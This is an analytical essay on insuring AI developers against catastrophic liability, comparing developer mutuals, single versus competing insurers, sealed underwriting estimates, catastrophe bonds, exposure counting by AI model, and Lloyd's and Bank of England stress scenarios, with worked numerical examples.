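Suppose five equally large developers form a mutual to cover one kind of catastrophe, which would cost $10 billion. Four of them each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing it, and the fifth has a 0.6% chance. The mutual's expected loss is $100 million a year. Leaving aside running costs and capital, each developer would pay $20 million a year if they contributed equally. If they contributed according to risk, the four would pay $10 million each and the fifth would pay $60 million.

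A flat levy avoids disputes over who is riskier because every developer pays the same amount. The four safer developers together pay $40 million a year towards the fifth's risk, so they have a reason to leave. If one of them left, the remaining four developers would pay $22.5 million each, and if a second safer developer followed, the last three would pay $26.7 million each. Equal contributions therefore require compulsory membership, which the nuclear law provides.

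They also weaken the riskiest member's incentive to improve. Suppose the fifth developer could cut its risk to 0.1% by spending $30 million a year on safety. That would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, so it is worth doing. The table shows whether the developer would gain financially from it, assuming that contributions adjust to the new risk.

| The fifth developer's position | Average yearly cost at 0.6% | Average yearly cost at 0.1% | Saving | Worth spending $30 million? |
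|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $10 billion | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, able to pay only $3 billion | $18 million | $3 million | $15 million | No |
| In a mutual with equal contributions | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| In a mutual with risk-based contributions | $60 million | $10 million | $50 million | Yes |

Friedman's case for shared liability starts with "judgment-proof" companies, the legal term for those that can't pay their full debts. A developer with $3 billion already ignores most of a $10 billion loss because it can't pay for it. In a mutual of five developers with equal contributions, its share would be $2 billion, which slightly weakens its incentive to prevent the loss, but the victims get paid. If one member made a $30 million safety improvement, the other four would save $40 million between them, so they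 would have good reason to insist on the improvement or even pay for it themselves.

Risk-based contributions give the best incentive, but somebody has to find out that the fifth developer's risk is 0.6%. Friedman's formula might not reveal this, because all five developers are equally large and would have similar computing power and revenue. If the fifth claimed its risk was only 0.1%, nobody could disprove this from the claims record, because it has a 94% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for a developer whose risk really is 0.1%.

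Even a perfect formula would leave some subsidy under Friedman's plan. Suppose each developer can pay $6 billion for a catastrophe it causes, and the others owe the remaining $4 billion in proportion to their risk. If the fifth developer causes the catastrophe, the other four pay $1 billion each. If one of the safer four causes it, the fifth pays $2.67 billion and the other three pay $444 million each. Counting payments for its own catastrophes, a safer developer pays an average of about $13.3 million a year, and the fifth pays $46.7 million. The safer ones pay more than the $10 million their own risk warrants because a bankrupt developer can't contribute to the shortfall it caused. Without the plan, though, the victims would bear that shortfall, which averages $40 million a year.

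### Would rivals police one another?

The best reason to think so comes from the nuclear industry. NEIL's members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings until the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs, an outcome few insurers could have brought about.

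AI developers in a mutual would have more money at stake in one another's conduct than nuclear operators do. A nuclear operator with one reactor bears about 1% of the operators' layer, while each member of a mutual of five companies with equal shares would bear 20% of every loss. The mutual could also get technical advice by borrowing its members' engineers, as nuclear bodies do, whereas an ordinary insurer would struggle to hire such engineers.

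But utilities mostly served separate regions, so an engineer from one plant could inspect another without learning how to take its customers. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector would need the details they most want to hide, such as training methods and unreleased capabilities. Friedman points out that many large American law firms compete and still insure each other through mutuals. Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out a mutual, but a law firm can show how it checks for conflicts of interest without revealing anything as valuable as a new training method. A developer mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors, with strict limits on what they could tell the members.

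The members would also own the organisation that inspects them. With only five members, losing one would remove a fifth of the contributions, so the mutual might hesitate to expel or even offend a member. If insurance were compulsory, expelling a developer could shut it down, and its four competitors would have a vote on the expulsion. I expect it would be hard to tell arguments about safety from arguments about market share. Trout would require the mutual to hold a high financial-strength rating, which should discourage members from setting prices too low for everybody but would not do much to prevent favouritism between them.

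Competition law restricts what rivals can agree to do. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful in the United States but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt, and Afroze wants qualified immunity for the sector pools. The exemption would need careful limits, because an agreement to delay new models might make the public safer but also protect the members' profits. Sharing a tool that detects dangerous behaviour is easy to defend.

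A mutual has a clearer advantage in paying for research. Suppose a research programme costing $40 million a year would halve the risk of all five developers, saving them a total of $50 million a year. No developer would pay for it alone, since even the riskiest would save only $30 million. A mutual with equal contributions could charge each member $8 million for the research and save each one $10 million. With risk-based contributions, the four safer developers would save only $5 million each, so the mutual would have to divide the research bill in proportion to risk too. Each of the four would then pay $4 million, and the fifth would pay $24 million to save $30 million.

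The most serious weakness is that the members supply the capital. A single $10 billion loss would cost each of the five members $2 billion, but if a shared failure caused a loss of that size at all five, each could have to pay the full $10 billion. Even a single catastrophe might scare investors away from the whole industry just as the mutual asked its members for money. NEIL's demand for good credit or collateral is a sensible precaution. For a developer that relies on raising new funds, collateral would be more convincing than good credit.

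### One specialised insurer or several

Trout expects a single insurer to end up with the whole market, whether developers form a mutual or the government compels insurers to form a pool, and thinks this would improve safety. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million on testing that reduces a developer's expected loss from $10 million a year to $6 million. It hopes to recover the money from next year's premium, but a rival that spent nothing can now offer the safer developer a lower price. Insurers that expect this will do less testing. A monopolist has more reason to test because no rival can take the developer away before it recovers the money.

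Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance, where monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. ANI's inspections fit the same pattern. Competing insurers may also underprice a new risk to win customers and collect claims data, which ANI has had no reason to do. According to the NRC's draft, ANI has provided cover for more than sixty years without the booms and shortages that affect nearly all other kinds of insurance.

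Monopoly also has drawbacks. A developer that thinks the price is wrong can't get a second quote, and if the only insurer overlooks a danger, no competitor can profit by noticing it. Trout also describes a case where a monopolist might make safety worse. When courts decide whether a developer was negligent, they tend to compare its conduct with normal industry practice, so a single insurer can reduce claims by keeping the normal standard low. It would ensure every member met that standard, but might oppose research that would raise it. As a remedy, Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent.

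The case for a single insurer is therefore stronger on preventing losses than on estimating them. Trout responds to doubts about the estimates by citing the record from nuclear power.

### What the nuclear pricing record can show

A 1981 study inferred from premiums that the insurers expected one serious accident in 400 reactor years. The government's estimate was one in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of accident data as showing that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

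A few accidents are too little evidence to show whether the insurers or the government are right about the accident rate. Suppose there has been one serious accident in 500 reactor years. The chance of exactly one is 36% if the insurers are right and 2.4% if the government is, so the evidence favours the insurers by about 15 to 1. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 90 reactor years to almost 1 in 20,000. Researchers can learn more by counting near misses, but they then need to model how close each one came to disaster.

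The later record suggests a lower rate. The United States has run roughly 100 large reactors for more than forty years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. At a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor year, those 4,000 reactor years would have produced about ten accidents on average, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 22,000. The insurers may still have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, because operators and regulators made plants safer after 1979. The accident record can't show how much of the difference came from those improvements and how much from an estimate that was too high.

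A premium is also a poor guide to what insurers believe. Today's premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover would break even if a reactor used up the whole limit once in about 450 years. Across 95 reactors, that would mean a full loss about every five years, and there has never been one. The premium also has to pay for smaller claims, inspections and capital, and allow for the insurers' doubts. Some of it may go back to the operators, since American Nuclear Insurers' *About Us* records premium refunds from the pool's early years. The 1-in-400 figure therefore depends on how well the 1981 study allowed for everything else in the price. The NRC's draft gives a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, which is about 1 in 19,000 reactor years if it refers to the whole American fleet.

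Trout has better evidence that ANI can tell a safer plant from a riskier one. ANI's inspection ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. These correlations show that experts agree about which plants are well run, although they could all be missing the same risks. The correlations provide little information about the size of the worst losses, because ANI pays the same $500 million whether an accident costs $6 billion or $57 billion.

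A developer mutual would have to price losses in the billions with much less experience. Five developers accumulate only fifty developer-years in a decade. If none of them caused a catastrophe in that time, the mutual could be 95% confident only that their average yearly risk was below about 6%, thirty times the average in the five-developer example.

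## Arrangements that keep disagreement and concentration visible

The finished slip for the $25 million AI policy would show that five insurers signed at $350,000, but not why five others refused. A regulator could find out by collecting every insurer's estimate before any of them saw the lead insurer's price.

### Sealed estimates

The broker would send all ten insurers the same file on the developer. Each insurer would then give a record-keeper, perhaps Lloyd's or a regulator, its estimate of the chance of a claim and the lowest premium it would accept. The broker would place the policy as usual, and the record-keeper would open the figures only after the insurers had settled their shares. This would amount to a noise audit on a live policy, except that insurers would state the risk and the premium separately.

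The table keeps the ten minimum premiums from the earlier example and adds a hypothetical estimate for each insurer. For simplicity, every claim is for the full $25 million.

| Insurer | Estimated yearly chance of a claim | Expected yearly loss | Lowest premium | Signs at $350,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | $100,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| B | 0.4% | $100,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| C | 0.6% | $150,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
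| D | 0.8% | $200,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| E | 0.4% | $100,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| F | 0.6% | $150,000 | $450,000 | No |
| G | 0.8% | $200,000 | $600,000 | No |
| H | 2.4% | $600,000 | $800,000 | No |
| I | 0.8% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
| J | 4.0% | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 | No |

Insurers F, G and I see about the same risk as the insurers that signed, but they refused because they want a higher price for committing capital or for their uncertainty about the risk. H and J refused because they think a claim is at least three times as likely as any of the signers do. A regulator would want to ask H and J what they had noticed. If both had found that the developer's agents could approve payments without a human check, the regulator would next ask whether the five signers knew. If J had just rounded up for caution, its estimate would be much less worrying.

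The regulator could not have learned any of this from the premium, because it would still have been $350,000 if all ten insurers had put the chance at 0.4% and differed only in their cost of capital.

The difference matters more when insurers sell many such policies. Two hundred policies at $350,000 each would bring in $70 million a year in premiums. Annual claims would average $26 million if the signers' average estimate is right and $200 million if J's is.

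Sealed estimates would also show how far followers defer to a lead. If G had sealed a minimum of $600,000 and then signed at $350,000, the record would show that G changed its mind, which the slip does not show. A narrow spread of estimates would be harder to interpret, because the insurers might all have relied on the same inflated test score.

The main cost of sealed estimates is underwriters' time. If a careful assessment costs $20,000, ten cost more than half the premium on this policy. Twenty assessments of the $100 million policy would cost $400,000, or 8% of its $5 million premium. A sensible rule would require sealed estimates for the largest placements and a random sample of the rest.

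An insurer loses nothing by submitting a careless sealed figure, so the minimum premium it submits should have consequences. If its minimum is below the final price, the insurer could be required to accept at least a 2% share if the broker offers it. An insurer whose minimum is above the price could be required to explain, before signing, why it is accepting less. It is harder to ensure that insurers report their estimated probability honestly. An insurer might report a low figure to avoid questions about its capital, or a high one to try to push up next year's prices.

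### A record of refusals

Some insurers would refuse to give an estimate. The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed tended to refuse when they suspected they were missing an important fact. The record should therefore list every insurer the broker approached and the reason for each refusal. If eight insurers out of fifteen refuse because their own reinsurers exclude AI, better testing of the developer's model won't change their decision.

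A broker could make the record look good by approaching only friendly insurers, or by sounding out the others informally. Underwriters may also avoid writing down their concerns, since a victim's lawyers could demand the document in a lawsuit against the developer. Legislators could protect the record from such demands, but that would withhold evidence of danger from people who may have been harmed.

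### Separately priced shares

When each insurer charges its own price, the buyer can see how the insurers differ without a new record. Separate pricing can also save up to $100,000 a year on this policy.

The separate prices would become worse evidence about the risk, though, once the cheap insurers learned to ask for more. A might ask for $340,000 although it would accept $150,000, and the prices would converge again without any insurer changing its mind about the risk. The buyer would also learn nothing from them about the insurers that refused. Separately priced shares are therefore better for making a policy less expensive than for revealing disagreement, and a buyer could use them alongside sealed estimates.

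### Checking estimates against claims

Once claims arrive, the record-keeper can score the old estimates. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there was a claim and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and an underwriter reports *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

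The expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so an underwriter does best by reporting its real opinion. But honesty improves the score very little when claims are rare. An underwriter that believes the chance of a claim is 2% but reports 4% worsens its expected score by only 0.0004.

It also takes many policies to tell a good estimate from a bad one. Suppose insurers disagree about whether the average yearly chance of a claim is 1% or 4%. A group of 300 independent policies would produce about three claims a year at 1% and about twelve at 4%. If the record-keeper chose 4% when there were seven or more claims in a year, and 1% otherwise, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever figure was true. A market of 300 small businesses could therefore provide enough data to choose between the estimates in one year, while five frontier developers would need sixty years.

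Insurers covering frontier developers could forecast events more frequent than catastrophes, such as the number of lawsuits in the coming year or whether an outside tester will defeat a model's safeguards within a month. Forecasting these events well is only indirect evidence that an insurer can judge catastrophic risk. The record-keeper should count incidents as well as payments, or insurers that refuse valid claims will look like good forecasters.

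### Competition rules on claims data and prices

Insurers would have to pool their claims data for this, and competition law is much more tolerant of that than of pooling prices.

In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts insurance from most federal competition law where the states regulate it. Trout and colleagues conclude that the law does not prevent insurers from pooling claims data. They think the real obstacle is that insurers hoard data they expect will help them undercut rivals. They want insurers to build a shared incident database, and argue that a private collection of AI claims quickly loses its value anyway because the technology changes so fast. CSIS wants the federal government to run a database modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses, and calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations.

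The American exemption is less reliable protection for insurers that share prices. State law can forbid agreements on rates, and the exemption does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let states proceed with claims that American insurers and London reinsurers had used a boycott to narrow standard liability cover. Reinsurers that jointly refused to deal with anyone who wouldn't exclude AI could face a similar case. The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the standard AI exclusions, once recommended complete rates to its members. Since the early 1990s it has mostly supplied expected claims costs, and each insurer adds its own expenses and profit.

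Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the EU has no general exemption for insurers. An exemption for joint studies of past claims expired in 2017, so insurers must now judge for themselves whether their arrangements are lawful. The old conditions are still a useful guide. Insurers could jointly compile the average past cost of a risk, but the results could not identify individual insurers, include their expenses or profits, or bind anyone to use them. Exchanging intended premiums is far more legally risky, because the European Commission's guidelines treat it as restricting competition by its nature. British law, which applies at Lloyd's, has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition.

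A sealed minimum premium is close to the information that competitors must not share. Publishing it would be unwise even if it were lawful, because collusion in Hatfield and colleagues' model depends on everyone seeing who refused to join a price-cutter, and a published list of refusals would show that.

Publication could also drive away capital. If E learned of J's 4% estimate and withdrew, the developer would need F, and the lowest price that fills the slip would rise from $350,000 to $450,000. Insurers that stay only because they don't know about a serious disagreement may well leave after the first big claim, so their capital is less dependable than it looks. But losing it today would still harm a developer that struggles to find three leads.

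Both objections are good reasons to keep the individual figures from the market, but not from the regulator. The regulator could keep them confidential and publish a yearly average of the spread across, for example, a hundred ordinary AI policies, without names. It should publish nothing about frontier developers' policies, because there are too few of those developers for an average to protect their identities. Even a confidential record could reduce capacity if the regulator responded to J's warning by requiring more capital from the signers, but capacity would then at least be falling because of the risk.

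### Catastrophe bonds

A published price for extreme AI risk could come from financial markets instead. Reinsurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors, and in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers do the same. A $100 million bond would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to hold the bond's money.
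2. Investors buy $100 million of bonds, and the vehicle keeps their money as collateral in safe assets that are easy to sell.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon, which does the job of an insurance premium. At 12%, this is $12 million.
4. If an event meets the bond's trigger, a condition in the contract, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the losses, and investors lose that much of their principal. If no such event happens before the bond matures, they get their $100 million back.

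The trigger is difficult to choose. A court award accurately shows that a developer owes money, but victims could wait years for one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment, but somebody has to decide in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. Because a trigger based on industry-wide losses doesn't depend on which developer was responsible, it avoids arguments about blame but gives each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court then confirms liability.

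The proposal also ties the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay less, although developers could game the index, as they can game benchmarks.

The sums would be modest at first. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support $350–500 million of collateral, at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

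Trout and colleagues are sceptical that such bonds would reveal much. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and the product is complicated, so someone would still have to do a costly assessment before a bond could be sold. Investors also provide the full amount in advance, which makes this capital expensive, and bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The AI Frontiers proposal addresses part of this by requiring developers to publish risk measures and accept outside audits, but much of the new information then comes from the audits, which insurers could also use. Bonds do clearly add capital from outside the insurance industry.

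### Why a bond's yield is not a probability

It would be easy to read a 12% coupon as a 12% chance of disaster. Reti and Weil's own figures show the mistake. They assume that investors will lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and that they will demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is unfamiliar. The coupon is therefore

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Nobody can observe the multiple separately from the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, so a 12% coupon could reflect an expected loss anywhere from 4% down to 2%. Even a known expected loss of 2% could mean a 2% chance of losing everything or a 4% chance of losing half.

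The bond also pays when its trigger occurs, which may not coincide with a catastrophe. For example, a developer could cause enormous harm but win in court. Investors would want extra compensation because a serious AI accident would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares, although some could offset this by betting against those shares.

Reti and Weil say that a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, but investors may equally refuse the bonds because they can't understand the trigger. Comparing two developers would be more informative. If both issued bonds with the same trigger and maturity on the same day, and one had to pay 10% and the other 14%, much of investors' general dislike of AI risk would cancel out of the difference.

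### Counting exposure by AI model

Even well-set prices do not show how many policies depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents relies on the same few model providers, cloud companies, data sources or connecting software. They want insurers to track this in their own portfolios and the Council of Lloyd's to track it across the market.

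Suppose an insurer has a $2 million share in each of 400 policies, and asks every policyholder which model its products depend on.

| Main model | Policies | Most the insurer could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 | $360 million |
| Model B | 120 | $240 million |
| Model C | 60 | $120 million |
| Unknown | 40 | $80 million |

If the insurer caps its exposure to any one model at $400 million, it appears to be within its limit, but it could owe $440 million if the 40 policyholders whose model is unknown all use Model A. A sensible rule would count those 40 policies toward the largest group until the insurer learns which model they use, which would give it a reason to ask.

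The answers won't stay accurate for long, because policyholders switch models during the year. Many also buy software from suppliers that don't disclose which model it uses. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track policyholders' use. This would be more reliable than a questionnaire, but the providers and their customers would have to agree to it. An insurer could evade a limit by counting two versions of one model as separate models, so the limit should apply to the provider as well as the version.

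Twenty insurers could each stay within a $400 million limit and still owe $8 billion together after one failure. Only a central total would show this, and it would have to include silent cover, where most of the exposure is. Trout and colleagues recommend that Lloyd's and the British regulator encourage or order insurers to end silent AI cover by a set date. Insurers would then have to decide whether each policy covers AI and so belongs in the total, though many would probably exclude AI.

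### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's already adds up exposures this way for other dangers. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describe events such as major catastrophes, and all syndicates must report what they would lose in the compulsory ones. Lloyd's also limits a syndicate's loss in a scenario, before reinsurance, to 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. If that sum is $250 million, the limit is $200 million.

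The existing scenarios closest to an AI failure cover cyber risk. CIR Magazine's *CyberCube launches three scenarios for Lloyd's RDS* described them in 2022 as a power outage, a widespread malware attack and a cloud outage. A cloud outage resembles an AI provider going offline, but not a model whose faults go unnoticed for months. Insurance Times reports that Lloyd's is stepping up its disaster scenarios while it works on clearer cyber wordings. Syndicates can also devise alternative scenarios, and an AI failure would fit naturally there, but the 80% limit does not apply to them.

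For 2027, Lloyd's wants syndicates to report a realistic forecast of their maximum loss, consistent with the model they use to set their capital. Some had previously reported the most they would ever be willing to lose. The change makes sense for hurricanes, because adding up inflated figures doesn't produce a useful total. For AI, however, a syndicate whose capital model underestimates how many policies one failure would affect will also report too low a scenario loss. Lloyd's should therefore ask for two figures in an AI scenario, the forecast loss and the full limits of every policy that depends on the AI model. Syndicates can calculate the second without estimating any probabilities. If syndicates with similar limits forecast very different losses, Lloyd's would also learn that they disagree about the risk.

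### Supervisory stress tests

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran its first Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, responded to three weeks of simulated events: a financial downturn, natural catastrophes and a ransomware attack that disrupted manufacturing. The test therefore covered cyber losses accumulating across many policies, but the reported scenarios did not include the failure of a widely used AI model.

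In the cyber exercise, insurers varied considerably in how they assessed their possible losses and relied heavily on judgement. Several had trouble finding out which technology and suppliers their customers depended on, which they would also need to know for AI. KPMG (2026) notes that in a real crisis they would have had market data and messages from trade bodies. Without these, the exercise was less realistic, but the insurers' estimates were probably more independent, a little like a round of sealed estimates.

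No insurer fell below its required capital, though the PRA had designed the exercise mainly to test crisis management. Reinsurance reduced the insured losses by about 72%. Insurers might bear much more of the loss from an AI failure if their reinsurers had excluded it, or if the same reinsurers faced claims from all of them at once.

Tests like this are expensive for participants. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) reports that the industry complained about heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029, by which time developers will have replaced today's models several times. A short yearly AI scenario at Lloyd's would be cheaper and more current. In the United States, the Federal Insurance Office already asks insurers to model a terrorist attack each year, and Trout and colleagues suggest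 it could choose one that involves AI.

The Bank of England may test AI sooner in a different exercise, which examines the whole financial system. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), AI is one option for the next scenario, but the Bank has not decided. Officials' main worries are trading agents that all react alike, weaknesses in cyber defences and a collapse in AI share prices. A scenario based on these worries could be very useful to banks but still leave out the liability claims that follow when one model harms the customers of a thousand businesses.
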